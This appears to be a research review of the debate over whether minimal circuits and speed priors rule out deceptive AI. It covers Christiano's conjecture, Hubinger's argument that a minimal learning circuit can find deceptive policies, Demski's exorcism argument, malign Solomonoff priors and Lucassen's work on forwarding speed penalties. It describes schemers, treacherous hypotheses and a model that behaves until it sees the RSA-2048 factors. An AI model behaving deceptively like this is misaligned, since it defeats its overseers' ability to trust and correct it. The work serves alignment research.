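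A general reasoner might even need extra gates to stop it from thinking about the wrong questions. Another commenter considered a circuit that predicts what Christiano would say after n steps of thought, for any n up to some limit k. The circuit needs k copies of a one-step simulator, and one way to get the right output is to add a selector that picks out the result of step n, which requires more gates. If the simulated Christiano could instead remember his answer at step n and report it at the end, the circuit wouldn't need the selector, and he would have k − n steps left to think about something else.

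The removal argument depends on the assumption that scheming is an addition to a circuit that would otherwise behave. In this example, the extra thinking needs no extra gates, but preventing it does. The example doesn't show that the thinker would use the time to scheme, and a person who only daydreams for the last few steps is no threat. But it does undermine the assumption that removing every unnecessary gate from a circuit also removes all unnecessary thinking.

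### Tasks that contain agents

Christiano's example task was predicting his own behaviour. He is an agent, so a good predictor of him presumably has to do some of the reasoning he does. If the agent being predicted were hostile, the predictor would have to do hostile reasoning.

A commenter built a counterexample on this. Someone plays a series of games and trains a circuit to predict the opponent's moves, so the circuit contains something like an adversary. The commenter conceded that this seems unfair, because anyone who asks for an adversary's moves should expect an adversary, so they changed the example. The later games now differ from the training games, and the opponent knows it. In the training games, the opponent therefore imitates a different player, who looks for strategies whose best response is as easy as possible to counter. The smallest circuit that predicts the moves contains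 this imitated player. Anyone who relies on the circuit learns the best response and wins in training, then loses the later games to the counter.

The removal argument doesn't help here, because the scheming is part of what the circuit has to predict. It is less clear that the preference for small circuits is the problem. The hostile strategy came from the opponent, and a larger circuit that predicted the moves equally well would have misled its user in the same way. A later commenter asked whether the search for small circuits can ever cause deception itself, or whether the cause is always something else. If it is always something else, a penalty on computation might still be part of a solution, provided that the same penalty applies to any search inside the trained program.

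Predicting a noisy agent causes a different problem, because a small circuit can end up pursuing the agent's goals more effectively than the agent does. Suppose a powerful agent picks the move that best serves its goals 90% of the time and makes a random mistake otherwise, and the task is to match its moves in at least 85% of a million situations. The mistakes are random, so listing where they occur would take about 470,000 bits even after compression. A small circuit can leave out the list and always pick the best move, which still matches the agent 90% of the time.

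The commenter who proposed this example was testing a definition under which a circuit contains a daemon if it does more optimization than its task needs. The smallest circuit here contains a daemon by that definition, although it isn't deceptive and hasn't gamed a training signal. The example suggests that it will be hard to find a definition that covers schemers and nothing else.

One could exclude both cases by restricting the conjecture to "generic" problems. The restriction would set aside tasks such as "output whatever this schemer would output", for which the smallest circuit schemes because the task requires it. Christiano listed "generic" among the concepts he didn't expect to clear up completely, along with "daemon" and "optimization".

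The restriction is difficult to state without begging the question. If "generic" is defined to mean that a problem's smallest circuit contains no daemon, the conjecture is true by definition and useless. Excluding every task that involves agents would rule out Christiano's own example and most work involving people, and agents can also influence data that don't mention them, such as prices. Random functions involve no agents, but their smallest circuits are little better than lookup tables, so a theorem about them would not help with useful tasks.

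It seems more promising to compare the circuit with its task and ask whether the circuit does any scheming that the task did not already contain. But this requires defining when a task contains scheming, which is probably no easier than defining when a circuit does. Christiano expected attempts at a proof to produce better definitions, and thought it often right to choose definitions that make the theorem provable. Even with a good definition of "generic", the conjecture might fail, because a task can require learning without involving any agents, and the smallest circuit for it might still learn to be an agent.

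### Does a time penalty keep out simulated worlds?

Christiano's question grew out of a worry about Solomonoff induction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops this worry, which is that some of the leading hypotheses about a stream of data may be short programs that simulate whole universes, whose inhabitants manipulate the predictions. Schmidhuber (2002) had already objected in *The Speed Prior* that Solomonoff's method gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, so a penalty on computation time looks like a natural defence.

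How well a penalty on computation guards against scheming depends on how steep the penalty is. In the variant Filan and colleagues proposed, doubling a program's running time adds the same penalty as lengthening the program by one bit. A simulated universe that takes 10^30 times as many steps as an honest predictor is therefore penalised by about 100 more bits, or 12 to 13 bytes. That is little compared with the 10 to 1,000 bytes Xu allowed for specifying the universe. If the honest predictor's description is 13 bytes longer than the simulation's, the simulation still scores better.

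Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, nevertheless found an argument for safety under the same kind of penalty, in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018). He assumes that a program can be intelligent in only two ways: it can try every possibility, or it can have built-in knowledge that narrows the search, with each bit of knowledge halving the time. Suppose the task has a 100-bit answer. A program that stores the answer gets a penalty of 100 bits for its length. One that searches all 2^100 possibilities gets a penalty of 100 bits for its time instead. With 40 bits of built-in knowledge, the search takes 2^60 steps, so the penalty is 40 bits for length and 60 for time, again 100 in total. The instructions for searching add further length, so a program that searches never gets more weight than one that simply contains the answer. A solution that contains an agent is therefore at most as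 probable as one that doesn't.

Demski called his own assumption "very fake", and a commenter gave a simple counterexample. The problem is to solve 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, where every unknown is 0 or 1 and all that matters about a sum is whether it is odd or even. Trying every combination takes 2^1,000 steps. Gaussian elimination, which eliminates the unknowns one at a time, takes on the order of a billion steps, which adds a penalty of about 30 bits. Its instructions are the same length however many unknowns there are, so it gets far more weight than a stored 1,000-bit answer, even though it needs neither a huge search nor much built-in knowledge. The commenter thought Demski's assumption was more plausible for problems on which nobody knows how to do much better than search. If intelligence were like that, any intelligent program would need an enormous description, but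 the commenter doubted that intelligence is like that.

Another commenter tried to refute the assumption by counting the knowledge in human genes. By this commenter's figures, the genome holds about 4 billion bits, and all the computation humanity has ever done, some 10^36 neuron firings, would add only about 120 bits. Yet human writing seems to contain at least 10 billion bits of choices that chance would not have produced. As someone pointed out in a reply, a short program can have a huge and very improbable output, such as 20 gigabytes of the letter "a", and the genes might encode a short learning method. This weakens the refutation and supports the idea that a little advice can help a lot, but it doesn't restore Demski's exact exchange rate between advice and search time.

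Demski drew a lesson that holds up better than the argument. If intelligence were only search, a time penalty would make agents no likelier than plain answers. The worry is that if some kinds of intelligence work much faster than search and nobody fully understands them, the quickest way to solve a hard problem may be to run an agent that has them. Gaussian elimination isn't an agent, but it shows that some methods are both short and fast, and a time penalty doesn't protect against an agent that is both.

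*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that has to guess what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. The room might be on Earth, or it might be in a "zoo", a planet that aliens arranged to look like Earth so that they could control what the person writes at the crucial moment. A time penalty should count against the zoo hypothesis because simulating everything outside the room takes extra computation. The post is still pessimistic about this penalty, because the program could reason abstractly about how likely a zoo is instead of simulating the aliens' universe, and such reasoning can be both compact and efficient. A commenter objected that the program would still need to simulate the aliens to know what they want written. That would be true if their wishes depended on the details of their history, but much less so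 if any aliens in their position would want roughly the same thing.

In a 2019 exchange with Michael Cohen, who had proposed an AI design that relied on a speed prior, Christiano and Dai made a related argument. A fast and accurate model of the physical world contains many approximations, so its description is long. But a program that starts with simple laws and contains a capable reasoner can have a short description, because the reasoner can work out the approximations itself. After that initial work, the program also runs quickly. Dai added that the reasoner needn't have evolved in a simulated universe, since a directly programmed one would be faster.

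Cohen replied that general systems are slower at any particular task than programs written for that task. For each hypothesis that predicts well and plans to turn treacherous, there is another that predicts by the same method without the treachery, and it should be faster. This is the removal argument applied to hypotheses instead of circuits. But the faster program may have a much longer description, because it has to include everything that a general reasoner would have discovered. A penalty on both computation and length can then favour the reasoner.

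A strong enough penalty on computation might change this. *Some problems with making induction benign* reports a suggestion of Christiano's that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. In such a network no two connections use the same parameter, so training has to set every step of the computation separately. Similarly, a circuit needs a separate gate for each operation, even a repeated one. A circuit that works out the laws of physics before each prediction therefore needs gates for that work, which a circuit with the results built in does not need. In the exchange with Cohen, Christiano said that with a penalty on circuit complexity, a model might as well have everything built in that does not depend on the particular input. He called it an interesting open question whether this would avoid every problem of the kind, and said that his question about minimal circuits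 had been an unsuccessful attempt to address it.

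## Can the smallest circuit be one that learns, and then learns something deceptive?

In September 2019, Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a smallest circuit can behave deceptively. He did the work at OpenAI, with Christiano as his mentor. The removal argument concerns scheming among a circuit's own gates, but the gates in Hubinger's circuit carry out a learning procedure. The circuit receives a task, searches for a policy that does well on it, and then runs that policy. If such a circuit is the smallest one for some set of tasks, and its search finds a deceptive policy for one of them, then the smallest circuit behaves deceptively on that task, even though none of its gates were put there for scheming.

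### Turning many tasks into one

Christiano asked about the smallest circuit that solves a single problem, but learning only helps when there are many problems to solve. Hubinger therefore first shows that a set of problems can count as one problem.

He describes each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step. Number the tasks from 1 to N. Task Tᵢ has five parts, (Xᵢ, Aᵢ, pᵢ, Pᵢ, rᵢ):

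- Xᵢ is the set of states, such as the positions in a maze.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions, such as moving left or right.
- pᵢ(x) is the probability that the task starts in state x.
- Pᵢ(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′.
- rᵢ(a | x) is the reward for taking action a in state x.

A policy π chooses an action for every state, and Vᵢ(π) is the total reward it can expect on task Tᵢ. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average over the tasks reaches some pass mark B:

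(1/N) Σᵢ Vᵢ(π_learn) ≥ B.

Hubinger assumes that this circuit works by searching for a policy and running it.

He uses a test C(π, x), which is true if policy π behaves deceptively in state x. A policy is deceptive if the test is true in at least one state. He doesn't define the test further, but he has in mind a model that generalizes so badly outside its training that it fails in a malign way. His main example is a model that performs well because doing so serves a different goal, but he also means to include other malign failures. Finally, he assumes that the set includes a task T_bad on which π_learn finds and runs a deceptive policy.

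Hubinger then builds the combined task T* as follows, given here in slightly simplified notation.

1. Put the states of all the tasks into one big set X*, keeping states from different tasks separate even if they look alike.
2. In a state that came from task Tᵢ, allow the actions in Aᵢ.
3. Start in state x of task Tᵢ with probability p*(x) = pᵢ(x)/N.
4. Give the old rewards, so that r*(a | x) = rᵢ(a | x).
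5. Keep the old transitions within each task, and set the probability of moving from one task to another to 0.
6. Keep the old pass mark, so that B* = B.

The combined task amounts to drawing one of the N tasks at random and playing it to the end. Its expected reward is

V*(π) = Σᵢ Σₓ (pᵢ(x)/N) Vᵢ(π | x) = (1/N) Σᵢ Vᵢ(π),

where the inner sum covers the states of task Tᵢ and Vᵢ(π | x) is the expected reward from starting in x. If a policy expects rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks, for example, it expects 0.8 on the combined task.

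A circuit therefore passes the combined task T* exactly when it passes the original set, so the two have the same smallest circuits, including π_learn. The states of T_bad are all in X*, so π_learn is deceptive on the single task T*.

This requires a circuit to get the same input in both cases. If two tasks had states with identical encodings, separating them would require a label identifying the task, and a smaller circuit might be able to use that label. Hubinger's example avoids this problem. The task is to classify an image according to training data that are part of the input, so the input already identifies the task.

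### What the proof leaves open

In the discussion under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a commenter pointed out that the proof never uses anything about deception. C could instead test whether a policy ever turns left, and the proof would show that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks turns left somewhere, so does the smallest circuit for some single task. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that π_learn searches. It only requires that the smallest circuit for the set passes the test C in some state of some task.

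The commenter added that the converse is trivial because a single task is a set with one member. Asking whether a smallest circuit can be deceptive on a set of tasks is therefore equivalent to asking whether one can be deceptive on a single task. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made more general. He said search matters because it makes the assumptions plausible.

The case against small circuits therefore rests on two premises. The first is that the smallest circuit that solves some natural set of tasks is one that learns. The second is that this circuit learns a deceptive policy on at least one of those tasks. Neither premise follows from the construction of T*, and Hubinger argues for both informally.

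### Why the removal argument fails for a learner

If both premises hold, the removal argument must fail at some step. In the discussion, Hubinger gave the example of a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen because factoring it seemed infeasible. In an ordinary circuit, some wire would have to carry a 1 when the factors appear. If they never appear in an input the circuit is judged on, that wire carries a 0 on all of those inputs, so a smaller circuit without it would do equally well.

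A circuit that learns doesn't need such a wire. The learned policy has no gates of its own, because the search produces it as a pattern of bits, which a general-purpose part of the circuit then carries out. The same gates carry out different policies for other tasks, so their outputs vary and constants can't replace them.

This general-purpose part also has to be big enough for the most demanding task. Suppose it can run any policy that would take up to a million gates to build directly. If an honest policy for T_bad would take 600,000 gates and a deceptive one 700,000, it can run either. The deceptive policy does more computation, but the circuit has the same number of gates whichever policy it runs, so selecting for small circuits doesn't discourage the extra computation.

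One could make the circuit safer by building in the honest policy and using it whenever T_bad comes up. That would add about 600,000 gates, plus some to recognize the task, and the learning procedure would have to stay because the other tasks need it. The circuit could reach the pass mark without this repair, since each task in a set of 10,000 contributes only a ten-thousandth of the average. The repaired circuit is therefore not the smallest one that passes.

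A different learning procedure might use no more gates and never find a deceptive policy. The second premise has to rule out this possibility, which circuit size alone cannot do.

### Why not build in the finished policies?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah found the first premise strange. He thought that if minimizing size removes scheming because scheming is unnecessary computation, it should also replace a search with its result. People use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write the program directly, but the direct program would be faster if they had it. A program with several tasks could check which one it has been given, then run the best policy for that task.

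Hubinger had anticipated this in a footnote. He expected the smallest circuit to look like a lookup table when there are few tasks. But each new task adds to the table, while a learning procedure can handle new tasks without growing, so at some finite number of tasks, learning should require a smaller circuit than the table.

A circuit has no loops, so each step of learning needs its own copy of the gates. Suppose learning takes 10,000 steps of a million gates each, and a finished policy also takes a million gates. The learner then needs 10 billion gates, while stored policies for 1,000 tasks need 1 billion. The two designs are the same size at 10,000 tasks, and the learner is smaller only beyond that. At 100,000 tasks, the stored policies need 100 billion gates, while the learner still needs 10 billion. These invented figures leave out the gates that select a stored policy or run a learned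 one.

The crossover moves if the policies share parts. Suppose 900,000 of each policy's million gates are the same for every task. The circuit can then build those gates once and add 100,000 for each task, so storing the policies is the smaller design up to about 100,000 tasks. But a learner could also have the shared part built in, and might then need fewer steps.

| Invented assumptions | Gates to store N policies | Gates to learn | Learning is smaller beyond |
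|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared, 10,000 learning steps | 1 million × N | 10 billion | 10,000 tasks |
| 90% shared, 10,000 learning steps | 900,000 + 100,000 × N | 10 billion | about 100,000 tasks |
| 90% shared, 1,000 learning steps | 900,000 + 100,000 × N | 1 billion | about 10,000 tasks |

Sets with enough tasks are easy to think of. Twenty pictures can each be labelled yes or no, which makes about a million possible labellings, and each labelling gives a classifier different training data. Most of those labellings follow no pattern that would help with a new picture, so a natural set of tasks would be smaller, but the number of tasks still grows very quickly with the amount of training data.

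This comparison depends on counting gates rather than steps. A program measured in steps can store an enormous table and look up only the entry it needs, so storing would usually take fewer steps than learning. Hubinger made this distinction in his first reply to Shah. Shah countered that one could define a machine that simulates a circuit one gate at a time, whose running time would be proportional to the circuit's size. Shah later withdrew the point because such a machine can exist without being a typical way to measure speed.

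Any program that learns a task in a reasonable time limits how large the smallest circuit for that task can be. If the program can learn and answer within a billion steps, translating it into a circuit takes tens of billions of gates, give or take a constant factor, and the smallest circuit can't be larger than that. A full lookup table for an input of a few hundred bits would be vastly larger, so the smallest circuit isn't a full table. One commenter worked out that memorizing starts to compete with running a search only when the search takes time exponential in the length of the input.

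This ceiling doesn't show that the smallest circuit is a learner, though. It might be a third design that produces a good policy from the training data without searching for one.

### Search or a direct method?

Hubinger's main example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function. A convex function of one variable has a bowl-shaped graph, with no second dip where a search could get stuck. Gradient descent finds the bottom by repeatedly stepping downhill. Hubinger would be surprised if something like this were not the fastest method for the set of all convex functions, and he thought it would probably be better than a lookup table even for a large finite set.

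Some convex functions can be minimized without a search. The lowest point of ax² + bx + c, with a greater than 0, is always at x = −b/(2a). A circuit can compute this with a single division, so adding more functions of this kind never makes a search worthwhile. A more varied set of functions has no such formula and seems hard to minimize without some kind of repeated improvement.

Shah accepted that a table can't cover infinitely many functions, but he remarked that real-world tasks always have finitely many inputs. Even in the infinite case, he expected the fastest solution to combine very good rules of thumb that solve the problem directly. He thought that people resort to learning when they don't know enough about a problem to write those rules down, and that searching for whatever scores best on a fixed objective is usually very inefficient. As evidence against this view, Hubinger noted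 that people do use machine learning for tasks of this kind. That shows which solutions are easiest to find, but the question about minimal circuits is which solutions exist.

The example of convex functions supports only part of Hubinger's case. If gradient descent is part of the smallest circuit, that circuit contains a search, which would count against the broader conjecture that no minimal circuit is a mesa-optimizer. But the circuit searches over numbers, and the minimum it finds has no goals. For deception, the same set of tasks must favor a search over policies, and those policies must be complex enough for some to be deceptive. Neither Hubinger nor Shah gave an example in which both conditions clearly hold.

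### Storing and learning in trained networks

Experiments have found that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, switch from storing tasks to learning them when trained on more tasks. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a limited number of regression tasks, in which the network sees example inputs and outputs and has to predict the next output. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved much like the best possible method when the training tasks are known and only the one in use has to be identified. They did well on those tasks but couldn't solve new ones. With more tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression, a general method for fitting such data, and could solve new tasks.

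This looks like the crossover from stored policies to learning, but it may have a different cause. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen (2024) used theory and experiments on a small transformer to distinguish between two explanations. The first is that the network runs out of room to memorize. The second is that the parts that memorize and generalize develop largely independently, and the outcome depends on which develops faster. The evidence favoured the second explanation, under which we can infer little from the switch about which solution is smaller.

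*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also gives reason to doubt that the switch is permanent. In its regression experiments, networks trained on enough tasks to generalize also kept getting closer to the memorizing solution throughout 100,000 training steps. In some settings, they approached it faster than they approached the general solution.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence of two thresholds. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences produced by different Markov chains, each moving among ten states with its own fixed probabilities. With few chains, a network learned to recognize which chain had produced a sequence and retrieve that chain's stored probabilities. Above a first threshold in the number of chains, it began to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which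 also worked for new chains. That threshold depended on which circuits formed first during training.

Just above the first threshold, the networks generalized for a while and then switched to memorizing. The generalizing phase lasted longer with more chains, in a pattern that pointed to a second threshold beyond which a network would generalize indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve the chains at that point. This second threshold is the closer analogue of Hubinger's crossover because it concerns what fits into a network of fixed size, though it still doesn't measure the smallest possible network for either solution.

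The general method that these networks learned is also much simpler than a search for a policy. The network finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and counts which states came next. If state 3 has occurred eight times and state 7 followed it six times, the network predicts state 7 with a probability of about three quarters. The network learns in the sense that it adapts to a chain it was not trained on, but it does so by the sort of direct method that Shah expected, which has no stage at which a deceptive policy could be selected from a set of candidates.

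### Learning from a single stream of data

Hubinger argues that any sufficiently diverse environment could have the same effect as his combined task, without anyone having to put together thousands of tasks. He cites an argument by Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, that meta-learning, which means learning a procedure that itself learns, can arise spontaneously. People usually produce meta-learning on purpose by training a system on many tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that one long stream of data from a single source can also produce it if the system's memory is limited.

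They consider a source with an internal state z and a learner with a memory state m. At each time step t,

x_t = h(z_t), m_(t+1) = f(x_t, m_t), z_(t+1) = g(z_t),

where x_t is what the learner observes, and h, f and g are fixed rules. Both the source and the memory have finitely many possible states. Over an endless stream, then, the memory must return to at least one state, m*, infinitely often.

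We can cut the stream every time the memory returns to m*. If this happens at times 2, 4, 7 and 10, the cuts produce three pieces. The learner starts each piece with the same memory, so its memory at that point doesn't distinguish one piece from another. But the source may be in a different state each time, and that state affects what comes next. Each piece is therefore like a new task, with the source's starting state as a hidden parameter. If a training algorithm adjusts f using a long enough window of past data, it is in effect training on many tasks.

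Similarly, a reader with a poor memory who keeps forgetting which chapter of a long book they are in has to work it out from the next few pages. If this happens often enough, they benefit from getting good at it. Ortega and colleagues point out that engineers have little control over what a system learns in this way, and describe possible undesirable results as an open problem in AI safety.

A commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that this has much to do with mesa-optimizers. The argument shows that one source can be equivalent to many, but it does not establish whether the trained system searches. Hubinger answered that the broader point is that a system can learn a learning algorithm without an explicit meta-learning task. He thought this restated the concern about mesa-optimizers, since a learning algorithm is a kind of search or optimization.

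That last step is doubtful if a mesa-optimizer has to search through options for those that score well on an explicit objective. Much of what Ortega and colleagues mean by learning is keeping a summary of past data that is enough to predict the next observation. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After seven heads and three tails, the best estimate of that probability is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or two thirds. A system can make this prediction with two counters and a division. It learns the bias of each new coin and adapts as well as any method could, without searching.

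Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on prediction and simple gambling problems. They found that the trained systems behaved like ideal Bayesian reasoners and had a similar computational structure, meaning that one system could approximately simulate the other. In tasks this simple, meta-learning can produce an efficient rule for updating a compact summary of the past. More complex tasks may have no such summary, which makes a search over policies more plausible. So although spontaneous meta-learning makes it more likely that natural data reward learning, Hubinger needs a premise about a particular kind of learning.

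### Why the inner search might find a schemer

Suppose that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks searches over policies. Selection for few gates applies to the whole circuit, including its search procedure, but the policy it finds need not be small or fast. Hubinger's central claim about the second premise is that the fastest procedure for finding a program does not search for the program that runs fastest.

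The simplest search tries every program in order of length. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, from about a million programs of 20 bits to about a trillion of 40 bits. In a circuit without loops, every trial needs its own gates, so a small circuit can't test long programs, even if one of them would solve the task in very few steps. Pressure to keep the outer circuit small therefore favors short inner programs, which are the ones people originally suspected of scheming.

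The circuit also needs gates to run each candidate, so the inner program's running time adds to the circuit's size. If the search covers all programs of up to L bits and runs each for t steps, the number of gates grows roughly in proportion to 2^L × t. One more bit of length therefore adds about as many gates as doubling the running time, the same trade-off as in the variant of Schmidhuber's prior that Filan and colleagues proposed. A schemer that is ten bits shorter than an honest policy could thus run for a thousand times as long with about the same number of gates.

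Nobody trains a useful system by listing programs in order, and the smallest learner would presumably use a better method. Hubinger later argued that any fast search tends to find programs that are easy for it to reach, and that these are likely to be simple because simple programs take little to specify. This is plausible, but which programs are easy to reach depends on the search method. A method that starts from a large network and adjusts it a little at a time may find some long programs easily and miss some short ones.

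*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives another reason. If simple processes generate most real data, a learner has to favour simple programs to some extent to predict well. Without this preference, it would need more examples or make more mistakes, and might miss the pass mark. On this view, Hubinger's argument makes the safety of small circuits depend on the safety of simplicity priors. If simple programs that perform well tend to be schemers, a small circuit that learns will tend to find schemers.

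The second premise is therefore open to the same doubts as the claim that simplicity priors favour schemers in practice. It also has to hold inside a circuit with limited computation. A policy that schemes in the strict sense needs a long-term goal and an understanding of how it is being selected. That much knowledge is of little use for sorting pictures into two classes, so a learner for that task would rarely find such a policy. T_bad would have to be a much harder task, for which a good policy needs a detailed model of its own situation anyway.

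Hubinger's broad definition of deception makes the second premise easier to satisfy. It might count a learned policy as deceptive if the policy follows a convenient proxy and does serious harm when the proxy stops matching the intended goal. But a smallest circuit can pursue the wrong goal in this way without any inner learning, simply because the proxy takes fewer gates. The argument adds something new only if the inner search can find a policy that performs well for an ulterior reason, because the removal argument was supposed to exclude such policies.

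### How the argument was received

Shah called the hypothesis intriguing but wasn't convinced, because he still didn't see why the fastest program would have to learn a policy instead of having it built in. The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* treats the matter as closer to settled. It uses Hubinger's argument to rebut the claim that a strong preference for speed would eliminate the extra thinking that deception needs. It cites "strong reasons to believe" that, with enough variety in the tasks and a large enough model, selection for speed will favour systems that learn. The crossover makes this plausible for circuit size, but it is much less clear for running time, since a fast program can look up answers in a large table.

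Hubinger himself concluded only that a penalty on computation can't be a complete solution, though it might still be part of one. He wrote that the learning circuit is in a sense trying to do the right thing, because it searches for a policy that solves the task. The danger comes from what the search finds. This differs somewhat from the usual worry, which is that a learned program has a bad objective of its own.

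Christiano returned to his question in June 2021 and called Hubinger's argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer". He accepted that a minimal circuit might learn internally and so produce deceptive optimizers. He didn't think this was enough reason to give up on penalizing computation, because the counterexample relies on an inner search that the penalty doesn't cover, and it might be possible to apply the penalty to that search too.

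## Can the preference for speed be passed on to an inner search?

Ordinary penalties on computation favour a fast search but not necessarily one that finds fast programs, and Hubinger's argument relies on this difference. Researchers say a preference for speed "forwards" if the program it selects applies the same preference in its own search.

### Why a fast search settles for a slower program

Suppose a program tries n candidates before settling on one. It takes m steps to generate a candidate, f steps to run it on test data and l steps to score the result. Running the chosen candidate on the real problem then takes f* steps, so the total is

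r = n(m + f + l) + f*.

If a search tests 10,000 candidate programs, and each takes 1,000 steps to generate, a million to run and 1,000 to score, the total is about 10 billion steps. The final run of the chosen program accounts for one in 10,000 of these. Choosing a program that runs twice as fast would save 500,000 steps, but testing one fewer candidate would save about a million. The fastest search therefore takes the first candidate that is good enough. Such candidates are easy to reach, and in *Musings on the Speed Prior* Hubinger expects easily reached programs to be simple.

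### Christiano's reply

In his 2021 reply to Hubinger, Christiano asked whether the search for minimal circuits had caused the deception or had merely failed to prevent it. If it had merely failed to prevent it, developers might still get a trained program to penalize computation in its own searches.

Christiano sketched how this could work when the aim is to get honest answers and no single bad answer does irreversible damage:

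1. Suppose developers have a safe search, which performs as well as an ordinary one but never produces a deceptive model. It might, for instance, split a model into two parts and heavily penalize the computation in one of them.
2. They use it to train a model M that makes forecasts.
3. M runs a search of its own, which isn't safe. It finds a model X that does well on a small training set, and it reports X's forecast, P.
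4. A person with AI assistance has to judge P. They can't check it directly, because it concerns the distant future. Their best evidence is that X did well on the small training set and that X predicts P.
5. M could have run a safe search instead, found another model X* that did equally well, and reported its forecast, P*.
6. Where P and P* differ, an evaluator who understands the reasons for safe search will expect P* to be better, and will score it higher.
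7. Training on these scores pushes M toward using safe search internally.

Unlike a count of M's gates, which gives M no incentive to make X fast, an evaluator can reward M for how it found X. Christiano saw this as an instance of a general rule that a model whose internal work poses an alignment risk should take the precautions its developers would take.

The argument assumes that safe search forecasts about as well as ordinary search and needs about as much computation. If it needed twice as much, the penalty on M's own computation would push M toward ordinary search, even though the evaluator scores safe search higher. Less accurate forecasts from safe search would also push M toward ordinary search, since the evaluator would have to choose between a safer method and a more accurate one.

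The evaluator must also be able to see which search M used. M came from a safe search, so it should have no incentive to misreport this. But M's search might be in a form nobody can read, and X may influence what M reports once X is running. Christiano found it plausible, but by no means clear, that developers could apply a preference for speed recursively in this way.

### Running many programs in turn

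In 2022 James Lucassen, whom Hubinger was mentoring, looked for a preference that would be passed on to an inner search without an evaluator's help. Ideally, it would be a fixed point, meaning a prior P* for which the search that scores best under P* also uses P* to choose among its own candidates. He tried several approaches and reported that essentially none worked.

He began with a very simple search called dovetailing. Some programs never stop, so a search can't just run each one to the end before starting the next. In each round, a dovetailing search instead adds the next-shortest program to a list, then runs every program on the list for one more step. It returns the first program that finishes with a correct solution.

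A program that joins in round k and needs t steps finishes in round k + t − 1. If every string of bits counts as a program, the first program of L bits is number 2^L − 1 on the list, so each extra bit roughly doubles the wait before a program starts. Suppose only four programs solve a task, and each is the first of its length. The last four columns of this table give the round in which each program finishes, for different numbers of programs added and steps run per round.

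| Program | Length | Steps needed | Add 1, run 1 step | Add 1, run 100 steps | Add 10, run 1 step | Add 1,000, run 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 5,000 | 5,006 | 56 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| B | 8 bits | 700 | 954 | 261 | 725 | 700 |
| C | 10 bits | 40 | 1,062 | 1,023 | 142 | 41 |
| D | 14 bits | 5 | 16,387 | 16,383 | 1,643 | 21 |

On the basic schedule, the search returns B, which is neither the shortest program nor the fastest. Running each program for 100 steps per round favours A, the shortest. Adding 10 programs per round favours C, and adding 1,000 favours D, the fastest. Each schedule thus acts as a prior that trades off program length against running time at a different rate.

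By the time the basic schedule finds B, it has run about 455,000 steps, assuming that no other program has stopped. B's own 700 steps are about 0.15% of that total. Finding C would take about 110,000 more steps, and C is only 660 steps faster than B. Continuing to C would therefore reduce the total number of steps only if the search ran its result at least 167 times. The search also cannot determine in advance that C exists.

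To find a fixed point, Lucassen needed an outer preference under which the best schedule embodies that same preference. He found two reasons to expect difficulty. First, schedules with similar ratios can have very different description lengths. A ratio of 1 to 1 takes almost no bits to store, while 100 to 101 takes about 13, even though the two schedules would find nearly the same programs. Second, only certain programs solve a given task, so as the ratio changes gradually, the program the search finds stays the same for a while and then suddenly switches, as from B to C in the table.

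The same jumpiness makes it hard to prove that a fixed point exists. The relevant map takes each outer prior to the prior used by the search that scores best under that outer prior. Theorems that guarantee a fixed point commonly require the map to be continuous, and this one may not be, because a tiny change in the outer prior can make a quite different search score best.

None of this rules out a fixed point. Lucassen also doubted that dovetailing was the right model, because a strong preference for speed would favour a search that uses knowledge of the problem to skip most candidates. Such a search might pass on that preference better or worse than dovetailing does, but he had no comparable analysis of it.

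### Circuits without reuse

Hubinger's argument works because a minimal circuit can contain parts that are not minimal for their own tasks. Lucassen next proposed to rule this out by requiring the circuit to be a tree, in which no gate sends its output to more than one place. The circuit can still use each input bit any number of times. Choosing the smallest tree amounts to choosing the shortest Boolean expression.

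He sketched an argument that this preference is passed on. Because a tree can't share gates between tasks, it needs a separate subtree for each one. If one of these subtrees were larger than necessary, a smaller one could replace it without affecting the others. Every subtree in the smallest tree must therefore be minimal for its task.

Lucassen said he could not prove this formally, and the sketch has a gap. It works if the circuit must solve every task at once, with a separate output for each. But in Hubinger's combined task, the circuit receives one task at a time, so the same gates can serve several tasks without sending their outputs to two places. For example, suppose the circuit must copy a bit when a label is 0 and flip it when the label is 1. A single XOR gate that takes the bit and the label solves both tasks. That circuit is a tree, but it has no separate subtree for copying, even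 though copying alone would take no gates.

The restriction also makes circuits larger. A circuit that computes XOR with AND, OR and NOT gates uses each of the two inputs twice. Not counting NOT gates, the parity of 16 bits takes 45 gates if the circuit can reuse intermediate results. The same design written as a tree takes 255, because it has to recompute each intermediate result wherever it is needed. Adding numbers also involves reuse, even in a single-bit adder.

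Lucassen worried even more about generalization. A circuit might learn by evaluating many hypotheses in parallel and picking the one that fits its observations. In a tree, every extra hypothesis needs its own gates, even for the parts it shares with other hypotheses. This favours a narrow set of hypotheses, or something close to a lookup table. He thought the restriction would probably rule out all generalization, but left the question open.

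He also considered a preference for low circuit depth, and thought it would be passed on to an inner search even less reliably than a preference for small size. Like a limit on maximum running time, a depth limit leaves spare computation that a model could use for scheming on every task easier than the hardest one.

### Bringing the search into the open

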